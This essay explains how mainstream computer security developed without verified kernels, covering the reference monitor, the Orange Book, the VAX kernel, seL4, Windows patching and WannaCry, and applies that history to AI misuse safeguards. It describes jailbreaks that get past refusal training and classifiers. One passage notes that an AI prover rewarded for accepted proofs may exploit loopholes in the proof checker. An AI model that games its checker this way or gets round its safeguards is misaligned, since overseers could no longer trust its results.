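# How mainstream computer security improved without verified kernels, and what that implies for AI

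## Verified kernels, patching and AI safeguards explained

In the early 1970s, specialists advising the United States Air Force concluded that a computer could withstand a determined attacker only if its makers built it around a small core, or kernel, and proved mathematically that the kernel worked. Commercial computing did not take this approach, and the computer maker Digital canceled its own verified kernel. Software companies instead sold unverified programs, patched holes as people found them, and added protections as attacks got worse. AI companies now guard their systems against misuse in a similar way, which gives new importance to the old disagreement over whether security requires proof.

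Suppose a web shop lets customers look up their old invoices, using an invoice number in the web address. The programmer remembered to check that the visitor had logged in but forgot to check that the invoice belonged to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break the system's security. Anyone with an account can change the number in the address and read a stranger's invoice, and a ten-line program that tries each number in turn could collect the whole archive. That program is an exploit, a working technique for making use of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to deployed software that removes a vulnerability, and here it would add the missing check. If somebody ran the exploit before the software's maker had published the patch, the flaw was a zero-day.

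Honest customers would never notice this flaw, because they click on their own links. The patch fixes the flaw in only one place, so if the page that prints invoices has the same omission, that page stays vulnerable until someone finds that flaw too.

### The reference monitor and the security kernel

In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same expensive computers, but it trusted no computer to keep users from data they weren't cleared to see. It therefore ran separate machines, or cleared every user for the most secret item on the system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a ten-member panel that had looked for a better arrangement, and suggested that one might cut the cost of running the computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent. The panel worried most about what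 it called the malicious user, a person with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. Commercial designers had assumed a benign environment, so they built controls to contain accidents.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor. It treats every user and running program as a subject and every file, device or area of memory as an object, and it keeps a table of what each subject may do to each object: read it, write to it, run it. The monitor stands between the two and compares every attempt with the table. For a mechanism of this kind to count as secure, the panel set these requirements:

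- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception. If some group of programs may bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The panel's companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), equated smallness with being capable of proof.

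The panel checked Honeywell's GCOS III operating system against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs called on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not run on every access. If GCOS itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long and nobody could analyze it completely. Test attackers had already broken in several times, so GCOS was not tamperproof either.

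A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. Its designers pull the security decisions out of the operating system and put them in a small layer underneath, so that the rest of the system can contain bugs without endangering anyone's secrets. In the web shop, a kernel would hold the table of which customer may read which invoice. The programmer's forgotten check would then do no harm, provided that the shop's program ran with only the rights of the customer it was serving. (The panel insisted on exactly this for operating system services.)

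Formal verification adds a mathematical proof that the design or program meets a stated specification. The Kernelized Secure Operating System, or KSOS, which the American military sponsored in the late 1970s, shows how such a proof goes. Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, described the kernel as a machine that moves from one state to another each time a program calls on it. The designers first defined a secure state using two military rules: a program may not read data above its own classification level, and it may not write data to a lower one, since otherwise a Top Secret program could copy its contents into an unclassified file. Write *s*₀ for the starting state and *f*(*s*, *c*) for the state that follows when a program makes call *c* in state *s*. The proof needs two facts:

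1. *s*₀ is secure.
2. If *s* is secure, then *f*(*s*, *c*) is secure for every possible call *c*.

It follows by induction that no sequence of calls, however long, leads to an insecure state. The advantage of proof over testing is that it covers attacks nobody has thought of.

Verifying KSOS took a lot of work, even though it had only 32 kernel calls. The verifiers had to split the specification into five pieces, and the theorem prover needed extensive human help to prove enough of the theorems for a significant level of assurance. Perrine recalled that the designers thought the UNIX kernel of the day, with 10,000 lines and 48 calls, was much too big to verify. The proofs also covered the specification but not the code. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, a 1980 Defense Department paper, Walker rated translating a specification into code as one of the highest remaining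 risks and conceded that no method could provide complete security.

### The case against penetrate-and-patch

The obvious alternative to proof was to attack a system, fix whatever flaws the attackers found, and repeat, which security specialists came to call penetrate-and-patch. The military had been hiring "tiger teams" to break into its computers, and as of 1972 no team that Anderson's panel knew of had failed. Anderson still thought this was a poor way to make a system secure. The result depended on who was on the team, and fixing the flaws it found gave no assurance that there weren't others. If a team failed to get in, the system's security was still unknown. His panel also knew of successful break-ins to systems whose makers had claimed they were secure because every known bug had been fixed.

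The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already written in *Structured programming* that testing can be used to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence", because a program has far too many possible inputs for a sample to rule out bugs. He allowed for exceptions, and the blog post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them. The panel's demand for smallness relies on a similar exception.

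An attacker, meanwhile, needs only one flaw that the testers missed. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security specialist, quantified this imbalance in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a product with *N* = 1,000,000 bugs, each of which turns up on average once in *M* = 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. Someone who tests for *T* hours should find about *N* × *T*/*M* bugs, and the chance of finding any particular bug is about *T*/*M*, as long as *T* is much smaller than *M*. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. The defender, who has the source code and a large staff, tests for 10,000,000 hours a year and finds 10,000 bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only one in a hundred. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and one chance in ten, which would take ten times the hours and so overstates the defender's chances.) At that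 pace, the defender would need about 300 years to have a 95 percent chance of finding that bug, while the attacker finds a new one every year.

Ross Anderson considered some ways to reduce the defender's disadvantage. Perhaps only 1 percent of bugs matter for security, but an attacker with a hundred helpers, or a grey market for trading discoveries, would still need far fewer resources than the defender. One repair might remove a large class of bugs, such as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) that eliminates a common memory error. Or software makers could shrink the security-critical part until they could find every bug in it. This was the 1972 solution, but Anderson doubted it would arrive soon because it would make work harder for the application developers whom software platforms depend on.

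The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If some are much easier to find than others, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same ones, and the defender's hours will achieve more than the model predicts. How bugs are actually distributed is an empirical question, and the best-known conjecture about it came from someone who was not thinking about attackers.

### Hoare's question

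Tony Hoare, who had spent his academic career on methods for proving programs correct, admitted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) that the disasters his field had predicted had not happened. Code delivered by professional programmers contained between one and ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges running tens of millions of lines worked. Software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that one analyst had reliably traced to dependence on computers. Almost none of this software had gone through formal proof.

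He attributed this to programmers adopting the habits of other engineers. Experienced colleagues reviewed each design before the project could move on, and sent it back if its justification did not convince them. Testing helped in a way that Dijkstra's remark leaves out, because a severe test is a test of the people and methods that produced the program. A company that treats each failure as a defect in its methods writes better programs the next time. Programmers also over-engineered, making programs check for conditions that other code had supposedly excluded, ignore implausible messages, and scan the system's tables to reset suspicious entries. In one kind of system, that scanning raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Theory contributed too, though indirectly, through ideas such as data types, which let a compiler reject some mistakes.

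The remaining habit, removing errors as they turn up, puzzled Hoare. He compared it to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite instead of draining the swamp. This is useless against mosquitoes but seems to work for programs. Hoare suggested that some bugs cause trouble at once and others hardly ever do, so people can live with the second kind once the first is removed. The reason is that people use even the most general program in stereotyped ways, which exercise a tiny fraction of the possible paths through the code, so early testing and early customers soon expose the bugs on those paths.

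The remaining errors can be very numerous. In a mature system, he wrote, analysis of a typical newly reported error often shows that the same circumstances should not recur for 5,000 years. If users report a hundred such errors each year, the program must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them, and fixing each one as it appears would lower the error rate by only a fifth in a thousand years. At that point, he thought, it is better to leave them alone. He presented the division of errors into two populations as a conjecture and asked researchers to check it.

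This account explains well why software seldom fails by accident, but it breaks down when someone wants the software to fail. The figure of 5,000 years describes how often ordinary use produces the conditions for a failure, whereas an attacker produces them on purpose. The web shop's flaw might go a decade without showing an honest customer the wrong invoice, but a curious visitor can find it in a minute and then exploit it every time. Walker had noted that an intruder who knows of a flaw can generally use it quickly and repeatedly, with little risk of detection. In a building, by contrast, locks and fences need only delay a burglar until the watchman comes round. Some of Hoare's remedies are also less effective against an attacker. A quick restart works well for a fault that will not recur for centuries, but poorly for one that somebody triggers again a second later.

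Hoare eventually recognized this himself. Looking back after forty years in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) wrote that hackers had finally got the software industry interested in verification by exploiting flaws that no reasonable testing could remove, sometimes by running otherwise unused code. He called this development "totally unpredicted and unpredictable". That may have been true for people who worked on reliability, but the Air Force panel had described the malicious user 37 years earlier.

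### Language models and misuse safeguards

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, estimating at each step which fragment is likely to follow the text so far. The estimates depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. These are set by an automatic procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever it predicts wrongly. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. During training the model learns chemistry, biology and programming, and some of this knowledge could help a person make a weapon or break into a network.

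A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. Developers commonly combine several. In refusal training, they show the model many harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests. They run classifiers, which are separate models that screen the user's messages and the main model's answers and block whatever looks dangerous. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the people responsible.

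A jailbreak, the counterpart of a software exploit, is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is worse because it works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers pay testers to look for jailbreaks, then retrain the model or adjust a classifier after each discovery. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the patch takes effect for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy without the classifiers or monitoring, and can alter the copy itself.

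This is penetrate-and-patch, and the alternative that the Air Force panel recommended is hard even to formulate for AI safeguards. Refusal training changes the same parameters that store everything else the model has learned, so there is no small separate part to analyze. A classifier on the developer's server is closer to a reference monitor, because it is separate from the model and the developer can run it on every request. But it is also a trained model, so an engineer can't read its code to find out what it will let through. Verification also works only for errors that someone has specified accurately, as Hoare acknowledged. The KSOS designers had two precise rules about classified files, but nobody has a similarly precise definition of "help with building a weapon."

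Ordinary software has the same history of attack and repair, and people do their banking on it. Whether the same approach can work for AI safeguards depends on why it worked for ordinary software. The reason may be patching, or it may be changes that removed whole classes of flaw and limited what an intruder could reach. It may also be that most break-ins did damage that somebody could absorb. That history would be much less useful as a guide to a layered defense whose layers all fail at once for a shared reason, or to one that has to hold every time because a single failure could kill a great many people.

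## Digital's canceled VAX kernel and the market for verified systems

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, spent most of the 1980s building the kind of core the Air Force's advisers had asked for. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each running its own operating system. Customers could keep using VMS and Ultrix, the operating systems they already ran on their VAX machines. Each simulated machine had its own security label, and the kernel controlled which data it could read or write. An attacker who broke into one copy of VMS could reach only the data that copy's simulated machine was allowed to access.

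The developers also worried that somebody on the project might plant a hidden way in, so they kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing at outside sites began only in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn A1, the American government's highest security rating. Digital canceled the project in 1990 and never put the kernel on the market.

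### What an A1 rating meant

The rating came from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which the Defense Department published in August 1983 and people called the Orange Book after its cover. Until the late 1970s, the department had paid research contractors to build secure systems such as KSOS. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* credits Walker with the new plan, under which computer makers would build security into their ordinary products and a center inside the National Security Agency would rate their security.

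The lower classes required discretionary controls, which let a file's owner decide who else may read it. Class B1 and above also required mandatory controls. The system had to label every user and file and enforce the two rules of the KSOS proof, no reading above one's level and no writing below it, whatever the owner wanted. Class D covered systems with minimal protection. The table lists the other classes, with the number of evaluations that vendors completed between 1984 and 1998 according to Lipner.

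| Class | Official name | Main addition | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Owners control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Audit records; no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
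| A1 | Verified Design | Use of an approved verification tool to show that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The 76 evaluations covered fewer than 76 systems, because the count includes successive versions of the same product and a few databases and network components. Sixty-one of the evaluations were at B1 or below.

Even an A1 system came with no proof of its code. The maker showed that the specification obeyed the security model, but the program that customers ran might still not match the specification. Early drafts of the Orange Book had included a class A2, with proof down to the source code, but the final version moved it to a speculative section because nobody could verify programs as large as a kernel. One of the few finished code proofs, for the 4,000-line Encrypted Packet Interface, had progressed at perhaps two to six lines per working day. Probably fewer than 200 people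 could do such work. The VAX kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements. If each counts as a line and a year has 250 working days, a code proof at that pace would have taken between 33 and 100 person-years. That estimate assumes effort rises in proportion to size, and Klein warned in *Operating System Verification* that it sometimes rises exponentially.

Specialists disagreed about whether a design proof was worth having. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had written a leading theorem prover, argued in 1985 that a program deserves no trust until somebody shows that it implements the design. They called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" when one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He also said that commercial systems changed so quickly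 that by the time anyone had proved one, the vendor would be three or four versions further on. The VAX project did not settle the disagreement. Its developers admitted that they had never tied the proof work to the coding as closely as they wanted, and they had not finished the formal specification when Digital canceled the project.

### Too few buyers

The manager who canceled the kernel was Lipner himself, who had also taken part in the 1972 Air Force study. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that canceling was "a better business decision than shipping the product". Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. But the VAX model they had designed the kernel for was by then slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines, and to save time they had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers.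 The system was also meant for many users sharing one computer, and customers had largely moved to individual workstations. Export controls on the top classes would probably have prevented many sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to fix all this but could not convince itself that sales would ever cover the cost.

A manager's account of his own decision isn't impartial, but other companies had similar results. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to earn an A1 rating, but its original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Before redesigning it, Honeywell asked its marketing staff how many more customers an A1 rating would bring than a B3 rating. They said 5 percent at best, so the company did no more formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing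 to market it.

Government agencies were supposed to be the main customers. They would ask for strong security when inviting bids, then waive or weaken the requirement when a cheaper, more modern product was available. Secure systems were expensive partly because few people bought them, and out of date partly because evaluation took so long. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years in evaluation before receiving its A1 rating in 1991.

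Evaluation caused trouble even in the lower classes. A 1982 draft of the Orange Book cited RACF, IBM's access-control product, as an example of class C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it the lower rating of C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this feature would slow the machine too much. Vendors and evaluators also argued on an electronic forum about which parts of a system needed checks, and one entry defined the security-relevant parts as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The evaluators began to demand design documents that the Orange Book had not required for C2. Vendors hired people to write them, although their own programmers did not use them.

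Commercial customers were supposed to make up for the small military market, but few of them had any use for clearances. Banks, for example, worry more about someone altering account balances than about clerks reading documents above their clearance. In 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, mostly in the lower classes, where vendors could submit their standard products. But a C2 rating could mean little in practice. As of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with its floppy drives disabled and no network connection.

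### Controls that got in the way

The planners had expected customers to welcome mandatory controls once they had tried them, but there was already evidence against this. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes how military users fared with ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s that labeled files automatically. A new file received the highest classification of anything its author had opened during the session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it. Users would write a file, close it and find that they could not reopen it. The Naval Research Laboratory later tried the two Orange Book rules on military email. According to Lipner, the resulting system was almost unusable, and people also found it hard to use securely.

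Some of the difficulty comes from the rules themselves. In an office with people at several clearance levels, the program that sends documents to the printers must be able to read Top Secret files, so it runs at that level. The rule against writing to a lower level then forbids it to put an unclassified memo in the queue for an unclassified printer. Designers had to exempt such programs. Each exemption made the system easier to use but added code that somebody had to show was trustworthy, because an attacker who controlled an exempt program could move secrets to lower levels.

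The rules also allowed leaks that a perfect proof would miss. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared one can both open the same unclassified file, and the system lets nobody change a file while somebody else is reading it. The Top Secret program opens the file to signal a one and leaves it closed to signal a zero. The uncleared program reads each digit by checking whether it can write to the file. Specialists called this a covert channel, and it breaks none of the rules. Since users of one computer must share something, the designers of a kernel for IBM mainframes settled for making these channels slow.

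In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory imagined a computer, System Z, that responds to every request by lowering every label to the lowest level. Nothing is then above anybody's clearance, so every state satisfies both rules and the inductive proof succeeds, yet anyone can read everything. People continued to disagree about whether System Z refutes the model, but it does show that a security proof is only as good as its definition of "secure".

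By the late 1990s outside researchers were regularly finding holes in commercial software, and Lipner reported that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. By then an international scheme, the Common Criteria, was replacing the Orange Book. In 2014 its American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. This is strong evidence against grading products by their features and paperwork, but much weaker evidence against security kernels, because hardly any of the commercial products under attack had one.

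### Kernels without patches

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the 1972 panel, never accepted that the approach had failed. He had come up with the idea of the security kernel and later became deputy director of the government's evaluation center. By 2017 he was at Aesec, which sells GEMSOS, a security kernel that the National Security Agency had rated A1. Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) repeated his main evidence, that at least half a dozen systems built on security kernels had run for years, some for decades, against the spies of hostile states and "without a single reported security patch". Schell estimated that developing such a kernel takes 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars, but that its owner can then build new secure systems on it in a couple of years each.

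The record he described is remarkable, if accurate. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of kernel code and another 10,000 lines of trusted code outside the kernel. At Hoare's rate for professionally written software, one to ten errors per thousand lines, that would mean 20 to 200 errors. Kernel developers were more careful than most, and many errors don't affect security, but it would still be surprising if none did. Either the code was far better than ordinary code or few people were looking for the flaws.

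Few people had the chance to attack these systems. The original SCOMP had fewer than 30 sales, and the 15 evaluations at B2 and above included repeated versions of SCOMP and of the Xenix system that IBM had given away. Lipner wrote that SCOMP's descendant was the only such product still on sale in 2014, while Aesec said in 2017 that only GEMSOS was. Either way, the market was tiny. The independent researchers who embarrassed commercial vendors could buy the products they attacked or borrow a friend's, but they could hardly do that with a classified network's front end. Foreign intelligence services had a motive to attack these systems, but a service that succeeded would not have reported the flaw, so no patch would have followed.

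Schell had argued, like the 1972 panel, that surviving a tiger team proves little, and the same caution applies to a system that has gone decades without a patch. His better argument is that a small kernel leaves an attacker much less to work with. The lack of patches doesn't confirm that argument, though the sales figures don't weaken it either.

### seL4 and the cost of proof

Later researchers made the kernel smaller and returned to verifying the code itself, a step the Orange Book had abandoned. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions of an operating system, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and moves the rest outside, leaving around 10,000 lines of code to verify. Klein, who worked on such a project in Sydney, wanted the proof to extend at least to the implementation. Even the highest level of the Common Criteria required only an informal argument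 that the code matched the low-level design.

In 2009 the Sydney group completed such a proof for a microkernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines of C code. It showed that the code meets its specification for every possible input, and therefore that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe memory operation. The work took around 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof of seL4 itself, and most of the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The seL4 proof itself covered about three lines of code per working day. This was roughly the pace of the Encrypted Packet Interface a quarter of a century earlier, so the researchers succeeded with the help of a much smaller target and a long commitment.

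The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the C compiler, a few hundred lines of low-level code, and the routine that starts the kernel were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. The proof did not rule out covert channels that depend on timing.

The best-known trial of seL4 is also better evidence of how hard anyone attacked. In a Defense Department research program, engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird. They gave professional attackers control of one part of the software from the start, and the attackers could not get from there into the parts that flew the aircraft. Only one team attacked it, over a matter of weeks, so the 1972 panel's objection to tiger teams applies here too. But these attackers started from inside, and the engineers also had a proof that the kernel would keep the parts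 separate.

AI systems that write proofs could reduce the need for skilled labor, the largest cost in this history. Formal verification suits them unusually well because, as Klein explained long before such systems existed, a machine can check a finished proof regardless of who wrote it or how. Nobody needs to trust the AI system the way an evaluator had to trust a vendor's programmers and documents. Cheap proofs would also answer Neumann's complaint about moving targets, because an automated prover could repeat its work after every change to the code, allowing vendors to keep a verified product current.

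The checker would then need to be harder to fool. Klein noted that many verification tools are designed for users who won't look for loopholes in them. An AI system rewarded in training for any proof the tool accepts may well find those loopholes, even if nobody intends it to. A small, separate program that rechecks each step would reduce this risk.

Someone would still have to write the specification, and the military had trouble specifying even two short rules about classified files. Even if an AI prover had verified the Navy's email system in an afternoon, its users would have found it just as hard to use. A quicker proof would not have put Ethernet in Digital's kernel or got it past the export controls either. To overturn the old verdict, proofs would have to take little effort for software of the size people buy, and customers would have to want what the proofs guarantee. seL4 met neither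 condition on its own, since its proof covers a few thousand lines and does not rule out the web shop's missing check in an application running on top.

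## Windows updates, WannaCry and the race after a patch

Steven Lipner, who canceled Digital's verified kernel, later joined Microsoft and helped design its process for building software without one. Hundreds of millions of people ran Windows, and nobody was going to prove it correct, so Microsoft had to find and fix the flaws in Windows and get each fix onto users' computers before attackers exploited the flaw. Since April 2026, AI models have made it faster to find flaws and to attack them.

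### Worms and the monthly patch

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help. On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 servers running Microsoft's web software in under 14 hours. In January 2003 Slammer reached most of the vulnerable database servers on the internet within about ten minutes, and that August Blaster attacked ordinary Windows computers. Microsoft had published a patch before each of these outbreaks, and before WannaCry, the worst outbreak of the next decade.

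| Worm | Patch published | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 13 July 2001 | 25 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |

Microsoft's programs had too many flaws, and its customers weren't installing the fixes. The company worked on the flaws first. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then its chairman, told employees in a memo to choose fixing a security problem over adding a feature when they couldn't do both. Microsoft stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and reviewed the code.

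In 2004 Microsoft made these lessons compulsory as the Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner helped design. Before programmers write any code, designers list the ways somebody might attack the program. Programmers must avoid certain error-prone functions, automatic tools search the code for common mistakes, and testers feed the program malformed input to see whether it crashes. When a flaw turns up after release, engineers ask why the process missed it and change the process. Hoare had credited the same habit for the reliability of ordinary software. Microsoft reported fewer serious flaws in the first year of Windows Server 2003 than in the first year of Windows 2000, but both versions contained the flaw that Blaster exploited.

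To get more patches installed, Microsoft made their release more predictable. It had been releasing them as often as every week, and administrators with thousands of computers could not keep up. In October 2003 it switched to one monthly batch, published on the second Tuesday, but a patch that narrowly missed one batch had to wait a month for the next. Home users mostly didn't plan their updates, so in 2004 Microsoft used an update to Windows XP to press them to turn on automatic updates. With Windows 10, in 2015, home users could no longer refuse updates permanently.

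### From report to restart

A patch usually begins when a researcher, a customer or an employee reports a flaw to the company that makes the software. An engineer reproduces the flaw, since many reports turn out to be wrong, and judges how much harm an attacker could do with it. Engineers then write the fix, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and test the fix on every version of the product the company still supports. Meanwhile the person who reported the flaw keeps it secret. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publishing details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner.

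On the second Tuesday of each month, Microsoft posts the new program files and a short advisory about each flaw. It releases a patch earlier if attackers are already using a critical flaw. Companies then install the patch on a few computers, check that nothing breaks, and extend it to the rest in stages. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages this process for companies, as an example of a fairly fast schedule. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

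Attackers can read the patch too. If the web shop's programmer publishes a corrected version, anyone who compares it with the old one will see the added check on invoices and can attack any shop that hasn't updated. Windows versions are harder to compare because Microsoft distributes machine instructions rather than source code, so the comparison used to take a specialist days or weeks. Leaving out the advisory would not help much, because attackers could still find the flaw from the changed files, and customers would no longer know which patches were urgent.

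With open-source software, attackers can often see a fix before ordinary users can install it, because developers put the fix in the public code before they release the version that contains it. For the patches to the Firefox browser that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between the two was 19 days.

An AI developer that changes a classifier on its own servers avoids much of this race, because attackers never get the old and new versions to compare. They can still send requests and see which ones the classifier now blocks, but that is slower than comparing two files.

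### WannaCry

For years the United States National Security Agency knew of a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and kept it secret for its own use. Its exploit, called EternalBlue, could take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools and began offering them for sale, and the agency reportedly warned Microsoft. The rest happened in two months:

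- On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for every version of Windows that it still supported.
- On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue on the internet.
- On 12 May, somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 or more in bitcoin to restore them. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

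WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. About 98 percent of the infected computers that the antivirus company Kaspersky saw were running Windows 7, and their owners had been able to get the patch for 59 days before the outbreak. Many people first blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014 and for which it released a public patch only after the outbreak began.

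In England the outbreak disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. Government auditors found that every infected health organization was running a copy of Windows that either lacked the patch or was too old to get it. The health service's computing agency had already sent alerts in March and April. Some of the computers were inside scanners and other equipment that hospital staff could not update themselves.

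Patching did little to end the outbreak, which stopped after Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. The worm turned out to check that address before doing anything else, and to quit if it got an answer. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, another attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue again. It also stole passwords, which let it spread to patched computers.

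### What the patching figures measure

The time attackers took to exploit the flaw behind WannaCry can be measured in three ways. The National Security Agency was using the flaw before the patch existed, criminals could download an exploit 31 days after its release, and the worm came on day 59. Any statistic about patching has to choose events like these as its start and end.

Verizon, the American telephone company, publishes a yearly study of break-ins. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes patching records from 13,000 organizations. The records cover flaws that CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been exploited by attackers. Organizations had fully fixed 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time for a full fix had risen from 32 days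 to 43. An organization that took 43 days to install the March 2017 patch would have finished 16 days before WannaCry, but half of cases take longer than that.

CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median number of listed flaws an organization had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16. Exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 31 percent of the known ways into a victim's network, up from 20 percent.

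Qualys, a security company that supplied patching data to Verizon, reports a median of only 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, and Abbasi writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that this figure held steady. The median is most likely so low because Qualys counts each computer separately, whereas an organization has fully patched a flaw only when it has dealt with its last computer. In the same data, 35 percent of the affected computers or programs still had the flaw 28 days after CISA listed it, up from 27 percent a year earlier, and about 9 percent seemed likely to keep it indefinitely. The unpatched ones matter because an attacker needs only one of them. Abbasi concludes that manual patching cannot get any faster and that companies should automate it. Qualys sells such automation, but the workload did grow, from 68.7 million instances of listed flaws to 527.3 million in four years.

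Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, measures attackers' speed by "time to exploit", the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw. The number is negative if exploitation came first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts it at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives 63 days as the average for 2018 and 2019 together.

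Patching is still useful when the average is negative, because the average mostly reflects the number of zero-days in the sample. Of the 138 exploited flaws of 2023 in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, 97 were zero-days, or about seven in ten. If attackers exploited seven flaws 19 days before the patch and another three 21 days after it, the average would be (7 × −19 + 3 × 21) / 10 = −7 days, yet everybody would have had three weeks to install the patch for those three. Patches also help against zero-days, because other attackers start exploiting the same flaws later. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patch, and three more did so afterward.

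The old average of 63 days was misleading in the other direction. Mandiant reported that most exploitation in 2018 and 2019 came before the patch or within a few days of it, so a minority of slow cases must have pulled the average up. Attackers have become faster, but by less than the fall in the average from 63 days to minus 7.

### AI models that find flaws in bulk

These records all end before AI models began finding thousands of flaws. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it withheld from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,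 for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings, so the testing hours that Ross Anderson's defender lacked had become cheap.

Over 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 companies and organizations that maintain important software use the model. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

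Windows updates soon began to fix many more flaws. Microsoft fixed around 100 a month in 2025, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The July 2026 update fixed 570, which Microsoft attributed to discoveries made with AI, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026). The September update fixed 974. October's fixed 1,413, according to Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026), and November's fixed 1,094. Microsoft patched 1,139 in the whole of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026).

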